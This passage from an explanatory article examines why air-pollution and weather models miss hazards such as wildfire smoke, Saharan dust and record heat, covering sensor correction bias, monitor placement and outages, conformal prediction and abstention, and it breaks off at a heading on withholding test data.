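All four foundation models had a lower mean absolute error than persistence. For "Hazardous" air, however, TimesFM and Time-MoE scored slightly below persistence.

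Chronos-2 was unstable, which a developer who looked only at its mean absolute error would have missed. That error was ordinary, but the model's RMSE was far higher than that of persistence. RMSE gives large errors more weight, so Chronos-2 must occasionally have made very large errors. Its RMSE also varied widely between the five groups of fires. At 24 hours ahead, a constant forecast equal to the average of the test data would have had a lower squared error.

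Fine-tuning lowered the RMSE of Chronos-2 to 15.67, but its F1 score fell at all four thresholds that Huang and colleagues list, which range from 35.5 to 225.5. They recommend fine-tuned foundation models for sites without data of their own. For Chronos-2, their results support this recommendation for average error but not for warnings. The researchers do not report recall, so the share of hazardous periods that each model missed is unknown.

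The researchers suggest that the foundation models' original training data included very few series with values above 500 µg/m³, so their forecasts are too close to ordinary levels. The scoring may also have contributed, because the team used the median of the predicted distribution as the forecast for TimesFM, Moirai-2 and Chronos-2. For a rare but severe hazard, the median is lower than the mean, which the BiLSTM aimed to predict. These three foundation models can also predict higher percentiles, but the team did not test warnings based on those percentiles.

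The BiLSTM's lead may be partly an artefact of overlap between its training and test data. When several fires burn near one monitor at the same time, each of the monitor's readings appears in the record of every one of those fires. The 650,091 distinct readings became 1.73 million fire records, or about 2.7 per reading. If two such fires end up in different groups, the BiLSTM trains on some of the hours used to test it. Huang and colleagues do not address this. The overlap does not affect the comparison between persistence and the zero-shot models, because neither trained on the smoke data.

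### Record-breaking weather

The largest test of models under unprecedented conditions concerns weather, not pollution. In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) compared the AI models GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi with HRES, ECMWF's physics-based forecast. They defined a record as a value beyond anything observed at that place in that calendar month from 1979 to 2017, the period that supplied the training data. 2020 alone had 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. These records are not independent, because one heatwave can break records in many neighbouring grid cells.

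Over all of 2020, the AI models mostly had lower errors than HRES. For record-breaking weather, however, HRES was better at almost every forecast range, especially in the first few days. The AI models predicted temperatures that were too low for heat records and too high for cold records, and the error grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the record. Zhang and colleagues compare this pattern to a soft cap at each location, although a neural network has no fixed ceiling like that of a random forest. The AI models also predicted too few records, so their recall was low. They tended to be wrong about the same events, so averaging their forecasts would probably not solve the problem.

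Models can sometimes predict events without local precedent. Zhang and colleagues cite GraphCast, which forecast Dubai's record rain in 2024 well, possibly because similar weather had occurred in other regions. A global model's training data can therefore include relevant examples of an event that is new to one city.

Whether physics-based models are better overall at forecasting records depends on how the forecasts are scored. If researchers score only the records that occurred, a model isn't penalised for predicting records that never happen. Zhang and colleagues tried to avoid this by also scoring the cases in which the forecast exceeded the old record, and the physics-based HRES still did better. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) then compared HRES with GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and the weather version of Aurora for 2022.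 HRES tended to do best when only actual records counted, while the AI models generally did better on scores that also penalised false alarms.

One of those scores penalises a false alarm three times as much as a miss of the same size. For public warnings about a hazard where a miss does more harm, a score should penalise misses more. The AI models' errors were mainly misses and HRES's were mainly false alarms, so a public agency has reason to prefer HRES even if its score is worse.

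Biegert and colleagues attribute the differences mainly to miscalibration, or systematic errors in the predicted values, rather than to a weaker ability to distinguish extreme cases from ordinary ones. If they are right, a lower decision threshold could catch many of the missed records. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) supports this explanation, since GraphCast beat HRES for every variable and type of record after a statistical recalibration. But the recalibration used the same outcomes as the scoring, and forecasters don't have those in advance. The type of AI model may matter too. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (2026) reports that AI models that forecast probabilities did better than physics-based models.

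### Dust and the PurpleAir sensor

PurpleAir sensors estimate PM2.5 from the light that particles scatter. The raw values tend to be too high, so EPA corrects them with a regression equation that researchers fitted to readings from regulatory monitors across the country:

corrected PM2.5 = 0.52 × raw reading − 0.085 × relative humidity + 5.71

EPA has since adopted a more complex equation for AirNow's Fire and Smoke Map. *Correction and Accuracy of PurpleAir PM2.5 Measurements for Extreme Wildfire Smoke* derives this equation from sensor and monitor data collected in smoke. In *An evaluation of the U.S. EPA's correction equation for PurpleAir sensor data*, Jaffe, Miller and colleagues (2023) tested both equations on 50 pollution events: 28 of smoke, 16 of ordinary winter pollution in cities and six of dust.

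The corrected sensors worked well in smoke and city pollution, but in dust their values were five to six times too low. During 240 hours of dust, the regulatory monitors averaged 30.5 µg/m³ and the corrected sensors 6.4. Dust particles are larger than smoke particles, and the sensor's laser detects large particles poorly. The correction then roughly halves a reading that is already too low.

This is a relationship shift. At 50% humidity, a raw reading of 20 gives a corrected value of about 12. The true concentration would be close to 12 in smoke but about 65 in dust, and the equation can't distinguish the two from the raw reading and humidity.

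All six dust events came from a cloud of Saharan dust that reached the southern United States in June 2020. It raised daily averages in many places to between 60 and 103 µg/m³, which is "Unhealthy" on the AQI. A corrected sensor would have shown roughly 11 to 19, or "Moderate". Its readings would still have risen and fallen with the dust, so checking only the correlation would not have exposed the error.

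One dust cloud is narrow evidence for a general claim, but Jaffe and colleagues found the same underestimate, by a factor of five to six, at Keeler, California, where dust blows off the dry bed of Owens Lake. To correct it, they used the ratio of small to large particles counted by the sensor, which is lower in dust. When the ratio fell below 190, they multiplied the equation's corrected value by 5.6. At Keeler, this cut the average error in dust from 51.4 to 1.3 µg/m³.

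The repair, fitted at one site to correct false negatives in dust, did not transfer well to the original 50 events. It moderately improved four of the six dust events, but it also classified some hours of smoke as dust and multiplied their values. This caused false alarms, with values for several smoke events about four to six times too high.

### When satellite data go missing

Many pollution maps use satellite measurements of aerosol optical depth, which is a measure of how much light particles block. Clouds hide the air below them, so the processing software discards cloudy pixels. Thick smoke is bright like clouds, so the software may classify it as cloud and discard it too. Data can therefore be missing on the days when smoke is thickest.

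Suppose ten of 100 summer days have thick smoke. The satellite data are missing on six of those ten days and on 20 of the other 90. If the developer fills each gap with the seasonal average, the model receives an ordinary smoke value on six of the ten smoky days. If the developer leaves out days with gaps, the test includes only four smoky days. A model that flags all four has a measured recall of 100%, although it gave no warning on the other six.

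In this example, a missing satellite value is itself a sign of danger, because smoke is present on 23% of days with missing data but only 5% of days with complete data. A developer can use this by giving the model a separate input that records whether the value is missing. But in a cloudy winter, clouds cause most of the missing values, so a model trained on summer data would produce many false alarms.

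Clouds and thick smoke can also hide the fire itself, which then goes missing from physics-based forecasts such as HRRR-Smoke.

### Borrowing data from another place

A city with few past measurements can adapt a model trained elsewhere to its local data, which is called transfer learning. The adapted model may retain patterns that don't apply locally. Weather and station locations differ between regions, which shifts the inputs. Emissions and particle chemistry also differ, which can change the relationship between the inputs and PM2.5.

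*Shift-Aware Transfer Learning with Adaptive Dual-Encoder Fusion for PM2.5 Forecasting* (Band and Mohammadi, 2026) transfers a model from ten American monitoring locations, mostly in Florida, to 77 stations in Taiwan. Its main design has two branches, one trained on the American data and one on the Taiwanese data, and combines their outputs to forecast PM2.5 one hour ahead.

| Model tested in Taiwan | Mean squared error |
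|---|---|
| Trained on Taiwan only | 22.05 |
| American model, adapted directly | 23.59 |
| American model, adapted in stages | 22.83 |
| Two branches, American branch fixed | 21.90 |
| Two-branch design without the American branch | 21.70 |
| Two branches, American branch also adapted | 21.66 |

Direct transfer was 7% worse than using no American data. The best version had both branches, but removing only the American branch raised the error by just 0.2%. Band and Mohammadi ran each version once, from a single random starting point, so a difference that small could easily be chance. The experiment therefore provides hardly any evidence that borrowed data help, though it does show that they can do harm.

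Taiwan is also a poor test case for places with little data, because it had two years of hourly readings from 77 stations, more stations than the supposedly data-rich source. A better test would use a few months of data from one or two Taiwanese stations. Band and Mohammadi found that all the main models made larger errors at high concentrations, but they did not report how many dangerous hours any model missed.

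### Can a model detect that it is out of range?

Developers often measure a random forest's uncertainty by how much its trees disagree, but this disagreement may not increase in unfamiliar conditions. In the four-day example, each tree gives the same answer for a smoke reading of 5 as for one of 500, so the trees disagree equally at both readings. Meyer and Pebesma (2020) illustrate this in *Predicting into unknown space?* with a forest whose prediction intervals keep a constant width outside the training data, while those of a linear regression widen.

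They propose measuring how far a new case lies from the training data, in five steps:

1. Put all the inputs on a common scale by subtracting each input's training average and dividing by its standard deviation.
2. Multiply each input by its importance in the model, so that differences in a decisive input count for more.
3. Find the distance from the new case to the nearest training case.
4. Divide this by the average distance between pairs of training cases. The result is the dissimilarity index, which is 0 for a case identical to a training case.
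5. Calculate the index for every training case too, using the nearest case from a different cross-validation group. The value that 95% of training cases stay below becomes the cut-off.

New cases at or below the cut-off lie in the model's "area of applicability", where its average error should be about the same as in cross-validation.

Suppose a beach model uses rain, with an importance of 3, and wave height, with an importance of 1. A storm brings 60 mm of rain. The nearest training day had 35 mm, which is 2.5 standard deviations less, and its wave height differed by half a standard deviation. Multiplying each difference by its importance gives 7.5 and 0.5, so the distance is √(7.5² + 0.5²), or about 7.5. If training days are 4 apart on average, the index is 7.5 / 4, or about 1.9. This is above the cut-off of 0.6, so the model should not be trusted on that day.

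Meyer and Pebesma tested the method on 972 simulated mapping tasks for Europe, in which they knew the true value everywhere. The actual error matched the cross-validation error on average inside the area of applicability and was considerably larger outside it. In one example with values between 0 and 1, cross-validation gave an RMSE of 0.08, and the actual RMSE was 0.07 inside the area and 0.38 outside. The index also followed the pattern of the true errors, but the disagreement between trees did not.

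*waywiser* (2023) describes a later version of the method, with a cut-off at the 75th percentile of the training values plus 1.5 times the range between the 25th and 75th percentiles. The original method accepts a new case even if only one isolated training case is nearby, so *The CAST package for training and assessment of spatial prediction models* (2024) adds a count of the training cases within the cut-off distance.

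Inside the area of applicability, a model should do about as well as it did in cross-validation. If it caught few unsafe days in cross-validation, it will catch few inside the area, so being inside doesn't make a "safe" verdict reliable. Meyer and Pebesma tested the method on simulated values that followed directly from the inputs, which favours the method. They expect a weaker link between distance and error where the inputs predict the outcome poorly, which is the case at many beaches.

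The method cannot detect a change in how the inputs relate to the hazard if the inputs themselves stay the same. A PurpleAir reading of 20 at 50% humidity is ordinary, so the index would be low whether the particles were smoke or dust. On a dry day, the inputs for a beach with a broken sewer pipe would also resemble the training data. The change can be detected only with another input or a new measurement.

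### Conformal prediction and its guarantee

Conformal prediction adds a margin of error to any model's forecasts, and the margin comes with a mathematical guarantee. Suppose an agency has data from 99 past days that it did not use for training. It calculates how far the measured PM2.5 exceeded the forecast on each day and sorts the 99 differences from lowest to highest. If the 90th is 12 µg/m³, it adds 12 to every new forecast to get an upper bound. A forecast of 25 then has an upper bound of 37, which is above the limit of 35.

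The measured value will stay at or below the bound, which is the prediction plus a margin, with a probability of at least 90%. This is because the new day's difference (measured minus predicted) is equally likely to take any of the 100 positions in a ranking with the 99 past differences, and it stays within the margin if it takes one of the lowest 90. With n past days and an accepted failure rate of α, the margin is the past difference at position (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up, counting from the lowest. The guarantee holds even for a poor model, but the margin will then be wide.

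The argument requires the new day to be exchangeable with the past ones, meaning that every order of the 100 days is equally likely. Distribution shift breaks this assumption. If the 99 days come from quiet summers and the new day falls in a severe fire season, its difference is more likely to rank near the top, and the true coverage may be far below 90%. When only the inputs have shifted, statisticians can restore the guarantee by giving more weight to past days that resemble the new conditions, provided there are such days.

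Even without any shift, the coverage guarantee is only an average over all days. If 40 of 1,000 days are unsafe, a bound with 90% coverage can fail on 100 days, including all 40 unsafe ones. Coverage would then be 93.75% on safe days and zero on unsafe days. This is a realistic concern because models tend to underpredict most on the worst days. At 99% coverage, the bound can fail on only ten days, so it must hold on at least 30 of the 40 unsafe days.

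An agency can instead calibrate on unsafe days alone. It takes 40 past unsafe days, sorts the model's predicted probabilities that they were unsafe, and uses the fourth lowest as its warning threshold. A new unsafe day is equally likely to rank in any of 41 positions, and the agency misses it only if it ranks in the lowest four, so the chance of a warning is at least 37 in 41, or 90%. This guarantee on recall still holds if unsafe days become more or less common, because it depends only on what unsafe days look like. It fails if a new kind of hazard appears, such as a sewage leak in dry weather.

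A 90% guarantee of this kind needs at least nine past unsafe days, which many clean beaches don't have. It also doesn't limit false alarms. If the model barely distinguishes safe days from unsafe ones, the threshold will be so low that the model issues warnings almost every day.

### A third verdict: "unknown"

A model can return "unknown" instead of "safe" or "unsafe" when a case lies outside the area of applicability, when an essential input is missing, or when the forecast is below the limit but its upper bound exceeds the limit. Researchers call this abstention.

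Model B classifies 910 of 1,000 days as safe, but ten of them are hazardous. If it instead returned "unknown" for 100 of the 910 days, including six of the hazardous ones, it would classify 810 days as safe and be wrong about four. The false omission rate would fall from 1.1% to 0.5%, but 94 safe days would no longer be classified as safe.

Whether abstention helps depends on what the agency does on those 100 days. If it keeps the beach open, the six misses still occur. If it closes the beach, it in effect issues 94 more false alarms. Abstention is most useful when the agency has another option, such as sending someone to take a rapid water test.

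The cost of a test, C, includes the delay as well as the laboratory bill. If the test gives the right answer in time, it is cheaper than both warning and staying silent when the chance p of unsafe water lies in this range:

C / M < p < 1 − C / F

If a false alarm costs 100, a miss 2,000 and a test 20, testing is the best choice when the probability of a hazard is between 1% and 80%. If the test costs 90, that range shrinks to between 4.5% and 10%, and above about 95, testing is never the best choice. The calculation depends on a trustworthy probability, which a model can't provide when conditions fall outside the range of its training data. An agency therefore needs a fixed rule for those cases, such as always testing after a storm larger than any in the training data.

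The agency also has to tell the public when the verdict is "unknown". Otherwise, people may assume that no warning means conditions are safe, as they could when the Norcross model lacks inputs. A grey square labelled "unknown" on a map avoids this, but only if the agency doesn't replace it with an estimate to make the map look complete.

Abstention can also make a model look better than it is. Of the 40 unsafe days in the record, Model B flagged 30, called four safe and marked six "unknown", so its recall is 75%. If developers leave the "unknown" days out of the score, recall rises to 88% (30 of 34), though the model flagged no more unsafe days. A fair report would give all three counts.

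## What do sparse monitoring networks hide?

Most squares on a pollution map cover places where nobody measures pollution, so an estimate there can be wrong for years without anyone recording an error. At a beach, by contrast, an agency can test the water when a model returns "unknown".

A missing monitor can cause a model to err and keep tests from revealing the error. Suppose wood smoke collects every winter in a valley that has no monitor. The model, trained on data from monitors on open plains, estimates the valley's annual average at 7 µg/m³, when the true figure is 12. The developers then test the model against monitors, including some they withheld from training, but none of these is in the valley. The model's score would therefore be the same whether the true level there was 7 or 12.

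Regulators judge compliance using reference monitors, which are instruments that meet regulatory quality standards. Between 2021 and 2023, EPA had PM₂.₅ data from these monitors for only 630 American counties, or 20% of the total (Wells, Holloway and Martin, *Evaluating County-Level PM₂.₅ Monitor Placement in the U.S.*, a 2026 poster from NASA's health and air quality team). Acker, Holloway and colleagues examined 536 monitored counties in *Comparison of Policy‐Relevant Air Quality Metrics Calculated With Sparse In Situ Monitoring* (2026) and found that 408 had a single monitor and only nine had more than five.

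The share of counties without monitors is larger than the share of people who live in them, because agencies tend to put monitors where many people live. Zou (2021) reports in *Unwatched Pollution* that the counties with particle monitors between 2001 and 2013 held over 70% of the population. But people in a monitored county may still live far from the monitor, particularly in the West, where a county can contain a city, a desert and a mountain range.

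### How many people live in wrongly classified areas?

Researchers estimate pollution between monitors by using a chemical transport model or machine learning to convert satellite measurements of aerosol optical depth into ground-level concentrations. They then calibrate the result against ground monitors. The resulting map is still a model's prediction, so when it disagrees with a county's official status, either one may be wrong.

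*Using Satellite Data to Fill the Gaps in the US Air Pollution Monitoring Network* (Sullivan and Krupnick, 2018) compared a satellite-based pollution map, with squares 1 km wide, to official findings on which areas met the annual limit, then 12 µg/m³. It estimated that 24.4 million people lived in areas that officially met the limit but actually exceeded it. Including them would roughly double the population known to live in areas over the limit, from 23.3 to 47.6 million, according to *New Satellite Data Twice as Many Americans Live in Counties Not Meeting*, a summary from Resources for the Future, the think tank where Sullivan and Krupnick worked. The paper also estimated that 5,452 premature deaths would have been avoided if the misclassified areas had reduced pollution as fast as the areas that regulators had correctly identified as over the limit.

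The think tank describes the 24.4 million as people living in counties that fail the limit. Some of them may live in clean parts of those counties, so the figure doesn't show how many people breathe air above 12 µg/m³.

A larger problem is that the estimate treats the satellite map as the truth. In *Bringing Satellite-Based Air Quality Estimates Down to Earth*, Fowlie, Rubin and Walker (2019) examined how much the conclusion changes when the map's errors are taken into account. They used two maps for 2005, when the annual limit was 15 µg/m³, and compared the mapped concentration in each census block group (about the size of a neighbourhood) with the official status of its county. Counties without a monitor counted as meeting the limit.

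To estimate the errors, they compared the maps with monitor readings in the 911 neighbourhoods with a monitor. They then used features such as population, elevation and land area to predict the error in more than 215,000 without one. This gave each neighbourhood a range that should contain its true value 95% of the time.

| People affected, in millions | Neural-network map | Map using a chemical transport model |
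|---|---|---|
| Officially within the limit, but above it on the map | 5.7 | 1.2 |
| The same, with every neighbourhood at the bottom of its range | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| The same, with every neighbourhood at the top of its range | 128.3 | 133.8 |
| Officially above the limit, but within it on the map | 33.1 | 42.3 |

The number of people wrongly told that their air meets the limit could be close to zero or more than 128 million. Fowlie called satellite estimates "informed guesses coming out of a very challenging prediction exercise" in an email quoted in Undark's *States May Seek to Hide Air Pollution From EPA, Experts Suggest* (2022).

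Errors matter so much here because clean neighbourhoods greatly outnumber dirty ones. Suppose 900 neighbourhoods are truly at 10 and 100 are at 14, and the limit is 12. If the map has no overall bias but its errors have a standard deviation of 1.5, it will put about 82 clean neighbourhoods above the limit and about nine dirty ones below it. Almost half of the 173 neighbourhoods that appear to break the limit are clean.

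The maps are also biased in the other direction. Fowlie and colleagues note that satellite estimates tend to be too low where pollution is high, which hides real violations. *Filling in the Gaps in Monitoring Data with Satellite Imaging* (Krupnick and Sullivan, 2018) reports the same problem in a map that was calibrated to North American data and was otherwise roughly unbiased. In a globally calibrated version, the values were generally too high. The number of hidden violations therefore depends partly on which calibration a researcher picks.

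The range from zero to 128 million is too wide in one respect, because it comes from moving every neighbourhood to the bottom of its range or every one to the top, whereas some real errors would cancel out. But it may also understate the errors in places without a monitor. The maps' developers used EPA's monitors for calibration, so the maps probably fit the 911 neighbourhoods with monitors better than they fit other places. Nobody can check how much better, because those other places, like the valley, have no monitor to compare the maps against.

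Fowlie and colleagues also question whether correcting the classifications would save lives. Scientists have found no safe level of PM2.5, so stricter rules help even in areas that already meet the limit. Using the neural-network map and the higher of two estimates of how deadly particles are, they calculated that a reduction of 1 µg/m³ would prevent 335 deaths a year in the areas that officials had wrongly cleared, and 1,982 in those that officials had apparently regulated by mistake. Reclassifying areas according to the map could therefore cause more deaths than it prevented, although this comparison depends on the same uncertain estimates.

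### The comparison under the limit of 9

Acker and colleagues repeated the exercise in July 2026 for the current annual limit of 9 µg/m³, using a newer satellite map and data for 2021 to 2023. A county's official value is its highest monitor's three-year average. For the satellite value, they used the level that 90% of the county's map squares were at or below, because this level best matched the official values.

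| 536 monitored counties | Monitors above 9 | Monitors at or below 9 |
|---|---|---|
| **Satellite map above 9** | 63 | 45 |
| **Satellite map at or below 9** | 52 | 376 |

The two methods disagree in 97 counties. If the monitors are right, the map identifies 63 of the 115 counties over the limit, a recall of 55%. Its "safe" classifications would still be informative, because 12% of the counties classified as safe would be over the limit (the false omission rate), compared with 21% of all counties.

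If the map is right instead, the monitors missed 45 of 108 polluted counties. Acker and colleagues avoid the words "true" and "false" because a monitor measures one point accurately but may not represent the county around it. The monitor and map values also measure different things. A monitor beside a busy road can put a county over the limit even if 95% of its area is clean.

Many of the counties where the map and the monitors disagree are close to the limit. In the 45 counties that are over the limit only on the map, the map averages 9.6 µg/m³ and the monitors average 8.2. In the 52 that are over it only by the monitors, the monitors average 9.9 and the map averages 8.2. Acker and colleagues raised and lowered both values by 0.5 µg/m³, about as much as the national average changes from one year to the next. The disputed counties changed category in roughly 30% of these trials, compared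 with 8% for counties that both methods placed under the limit.

Among the 45 counties, the gap between map and monitors was almost four times as large in counties with only one or two monitors as in those with more. This is consistent with a lone monitor often missing the polluted part of its county, although 45 counties are a small sample. Across all 97 disputed counties, the gap also tended to be larger where there had been wildfires, and the counties most prone to large gaps cluster in the West.

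The comparison covers only counties with monitors, but the main use of the map would be in the others. Holloway, Acker and colleagues (2026), in *Applying Satellite‐Derived PM2.5 Data to Policy‐Relevant Air Quality Metrics*, evaluate satellite maps as a way for the American Lung Association to grade counties without monitors in its annual report. Respiratory Therapy, a trade magazine, reports that 63 unmonitored counties would receive failing grades. (These are not the 63 in the table, which all have monitors.)

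In monitored counties, monitor readings confirmed 58% of the map's "above 9" classifications. The rate could well be lower in unmonitored counties, where the map had no local reading for calibration. The 63 counties are good candidates for a new monitor, but a map estimate of 9 or below would not show that a county's air is safe.

### Do monitors stand near the hotspots?

A few monitors can protect a whole county if they are placed where the air is worst. Wells and colleagues tested whether monitors are placed this way. They defined a county's hotspots as the most polluted 10% of its squares on a satellite map. EPA assigns each monitor a "measurement scale", the size of the area it should represent. Wells and colleagues counted a monitor as aligned if that area overlapped a hotspot.

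They conclude that the network broadly captures the hotspots, but only 45.5% of monitors with the smallest scale and 57.5% of those with the next smallest were aligned with them. The unaligned monitors in these two groups were typically 1.4 and 2.1 km from the nearest hotspot. For "neighbourhood" monitors, which represent an area up to about 4 km across, the typical distance was 6.6 km. Most of the misalignment was in western counties.

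An alignment of 45.5% is much better than chance, since a small-scale monitor placed at random would land in a hotspot only about 10% of the time. This is at least partly because people and pollution both concentrate in towns. The hotspots are also relative, so a monitor in a clean county can miss the local hotspot without missing any dangerous air. The satellite map that defines the hotspots has the errors already described, so some monitors that appear misplaced may be in the right place.

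Undark reports that Krupnick and Corbett Grainger, an economist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, have both compared satellite data with monitor locations and think that agencies may be avoiding hotspots deliberately. State and local agencies choose most monitoring sites, and their governments face costly requirements if a monitor shows a violation.

Grainger and Schreiber (2019), in *Discrimination in Ambient Air Pollution Monitoring?*, asked whether income and race influenced where regulators placed monitors. They divided the map into squares and estimated how a square's chance of containing a monitor varied with its pollution and its residents' characteristics. According to *Corbett A. Grainger*, a profile from the Munich-based research network CESifo, they found that local regulators tended to choose relatively clean areas when federal oversight was limited. This tendency was stronger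 in poor neighbourhoods and those with many minority residents.

An agency can have honest reasons for choosing a clean site. Acker and colleagues note that some monitors measure typical levels in populated areas or pollution drifting in from other regions. A statistical link between clean air and monitor sites can't show whether agencies chose the sites for these purposes or to avoid hotspots. Grainger and Schreiber also measured pollution using satellite estimates of nitrogen dioxide, a gas from traffic and other combustion, so their result may not apply to PM2.5 monitors. Their result is compatible with the poster by Wells and colleagues, because agencies could place some new monitors away from hotspots while the whole network still covers many hotspots.

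Even a well-placed monitor can become unrepresentative after it starts operating. When China introduced automated monitors, local governments concentrated their pollution-control efforts on the areas around them. *Achieving Air Pollution Control Targets with Technology-Aided Monitoring* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) used satellite data to show that pollution next to the monitors fell by 3.2% relative to areas farther away. A model trained on readings from those monitors would overestimate how much the air improved in the surrounding districts.

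### Days without a sample

A network can have gaps in time as well as in space. Many particle monitors draw air through a filter that a technician must collect and weigh, so agencies save money by sampling on only some days. Zou found that between 2001 and 2013, 42% of American particle monitors ran every sixth day, 33% every third day and 22% daily. On a six-day schedule, a one-day smoke episode has a one in six chance of appearing in the record, and a three-day episode has a one in two chance.

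These gaps bias average readings if pollution differs between sampled and unsampled days. EPA publishes each year's schedule in advance, so anyone who wants cleaner readings knows which days to cut pollution. Zou compared the air on sampled and unsampled days around 1,193 monitoring sites that sample once every six days, using satellite readings, which are available for both.

At sites where monitors sampled every sixth day, particle pollution was 1.6% higher on unsampled days, about the same as the difference between weekdays and weekends. When one of these monitors closed, the gap at its site disappeared because pollution rose on the former sampling days. Sites with daily monitoring had no such gap. Both findings make coincidence unlikely.

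The gap is much larger than average at critical times. When a county's PM2.5 had exceeded 15 µg/m³ (the annual limit at the time) in the previous month, pollution was more than 7% higher on unsampled days than on sampled days. There was almost no gap when recent air had been clean. If a 7% gap applied at ground level, air at 37 µg/m³ on an unsampled day would measure about 34.6 on a sampling day, just under the daily limit of 35.

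Zou's evidence on who is responsible is indirect. Local governments were about 10% more likely to issue a pollution advisory, which asks residents to drive less and save energy, on a sampling day. This increase accounts for only about 100 of the 6,232 advisories in the data, so advisories can explain at most part of the gap. Large gaps were also more common in counties with many wood-product manufacturers, which often run below capacity and can adjust their output.

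The main weakness is the satellite measure. It covers all particles between the ground and space at about 10:30 in the morning, averaged over squares 10 km wide, whereas a monitor collects particles at ground level for 24 hours. The 1.6% gap may therefore differ from the gap in the air people breathe. For a model trained on the monitors, an average error of that size would matter far less than the errors in satellite maps. But the 7% gap occurs during polluted periods, when a correct warning matters most.

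More frequent sampling appears to help. At sites that sampled every three days, the gap was below 0.3% and statistically indistinguishable from zero. Agencies are also replacing filters with continuous instruments, although Zou calculated that converting the whole PM2.5 network would take until 2035 at the pace of the time.

### Monitors that stop before bad air arrives

Continuous monitors leave fewer gaps, but someone can still switch them off. In September 2013, officials in New Jersey closed lanes to the George Washington Bridge as political retribution, causing days of traffic jams. A PM2.5 monitor on the roof of a firehouse in nearby Jersey City stopped recording on 6 September, three days before the lanes closed. It recorded nothing for 13 days, its longest outage in a decade. The EPA investigated and attributed the outage to an equipment malfunction.

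*What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring* (Mu, Rubin and Zou, 2021) examined how often the monitor was working around 21 pollution alerts between 2007 and 2014, but did not try to explain that outage. The local authorities base such alerts on their own forecasts, so the dates are when they expected bad air. The monitor normally delivered data on 88% of days. That share fell by about 10 percentage points in the week around an alert, and by almost 29 points on the alert day and the day before.

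The team then applied the test to 1,359 monitors for six pollutants in 167 counties. For each monitor, they moved the alerts to random dates 5,000 times to see how large a drop could arise by chance. They flagged a monitor if fewer than 5% of the random trials produced a change as large as the real one.

They flagged 11.7% of the monitors, or about 159. Chance alone would flag about 68, so an individual flag is a reason to investigate, not proof of manipulation. But the excess came from monitors that recorded less around alerts, and the flagged monitors were clustered, with 60% of them in 14 metropolitan areas. In Phoenix, they flagged 23 of 86 monitors. Monitors in counties that already violated a federal limit were 6.6 percentage points more likely to be flagged.

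EPA officials told Mu and colleagues that agencies may take monitors offline for maintenance to prepare them for a coming pollution episode. The rules typically allow a monitor to miss up to 25% of its scheduled samples in a quarter. The higher outage rate in counties with violations fits manipulation better, although agencies there may also take more care over maintenance. Mu and colleagues ruled out bad weather disabling the equipment, since machine-learning models could not predict the outages from weather data.

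Missing readings affect a model trained on the record in the same way, whatever the motive. Mu and colleagues estimated the missing PM2.5 values at the flagged monitors from other monitors within 20 miles. About 23% of the missing days would have exceeded 15 µg/m³ and 2.7% would have exceeded 35 µg/m³, or 0.8 days a year per monitor. At the other monitors, missing days were no more polluted than recorded ones. Nearby readings were available for only 39% of the missing days, but a machine-learning map covering all the missing days showed the same pattern.

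### How missing high readings bias training and testing

If a power cut removes days at random, a model has less data, but the remaining days still represent the whole. Data are "missing not at random" when the chance that a reading is missing depends on the value that would have been recorded. Collecting more data of the same kind would not fix the error this causes, because the new data would have the same gaps.

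Suppose a city's air is unsafe on 40 of 1,000 days. On 20 of those days the air is still, and on the other 20 an east wind carries pollution from a factory. A simple model learns the risk for each kind of weather and issues a warning when that risk is above 10%. But the monitor is off on 15 of the 20 unsafe days with an east wind.

| | All days | Days in the record |
|---|---|---|
| Still air: unsafe days | 20 of 50 (40%) | 20 of 50 (40%) |
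| East wind: unsafe days | 20 of 100 (20%) | 5 of 85 (5.9%) |
| Other weather: unsafe days | 0 of 850 | 0 of 850 |

With complete data, the model would warn in still air and in an east wind, catching all 40 unsafe days. With the incomplete record, it estimates the risk in an east wind at only 5.9% and classifies those days as safe, so it catches 20 of the 40 unsafe days.

The developers will not discover this if they test the model on the same kind of record:

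| Model trained on the incomplete record | Tested on all days | Tested on the record |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe days caught | 20 of 40 | 20 of 25 |
| Recall | 50% | 80% |
| Wrong "safe" verdicts | 20 of 950 | 5 of 935 |
| False omission rate | 2.1% | 0.5% |

The missing readings caused the false negatives and also kept most of them out of the score. Deleting high readings as outliers has the same effect, as when the Chattahoochee modellers removed readings from suspected sewage leaks. Placing a monitor upwind of the factory does too, because it would never record the pollution.

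Missing data can also make a model look worse than it is. The monitor shutdowns that Mu and colleagues found occur around pollution alerts, when the forecast has already warned people. If a developer leaves those days out of a test, the test omits some of the existing forecast's correct warnings and may understate its recall. Chicago's weekend beach samples have a different bias. Managers took many of them after high readings, so the samples over-represent contaminated water.

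A developer who knows which days are missing can at least calculate how much they could change the model's recall. In the example, the model classified all 15 missing days as safe. Its recall is 80% (20 of 25) if all of those days were safe, and 50% (20 of 40) if all were unsafe. Reporting recall as "50% to 80%" would warn users about the missing data without anyone having to guess the missing values.

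Regulators can also reduce the incentive to leave gaps in monitoring data. When EPA uses PM2.5 data to judge compliance, it generally ignores missing days, which in effect treats them as average. Its Acid Rain Program, which limits sulphur dioxide from power plants, is much stricter. Mu and colleagues report that if a plant's monitor provides less than 90% of its hourly data, EPA fills the gaps with the highest value from the previous 720 hours. A plant then gains nothing by switching off its monitor when emissions are high. They suggest a milder rule for air quality monitors, in which an estimate from neighbouring monitors would fill each gap and could prompt an investigation.

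Neither remedy works for a place that has never had a monitor, because it has no earlier readings to substitute and no known days to count as missing. Recall there could be anywhere from 0% to 100% until someone takes measurements.

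## Which tests before use would expose false negatives?

Even where measurements exist, a test can fail to reveal a model's false negatives if the test data are too similar to the training data. In their developers' cross-validation, two machine-learning datasets of daily PM2.5 in the United States accounted for 73% to 86% of the variation in the measurements (an R² of 0.73 to 0.86). In *Evaluation of Model-Based PM2.5 Estimates for Exposure Assessment During Wildfire Smoke Episodes*, Considine, Hao and colleagues (2022) compared both datasets with mobile monitors near wildfires and found an R² of only 0.07 and 0.15. Whether developers find such a failure before the model is used depends largely on which data they withhold from training.

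### Four ways to withhold data

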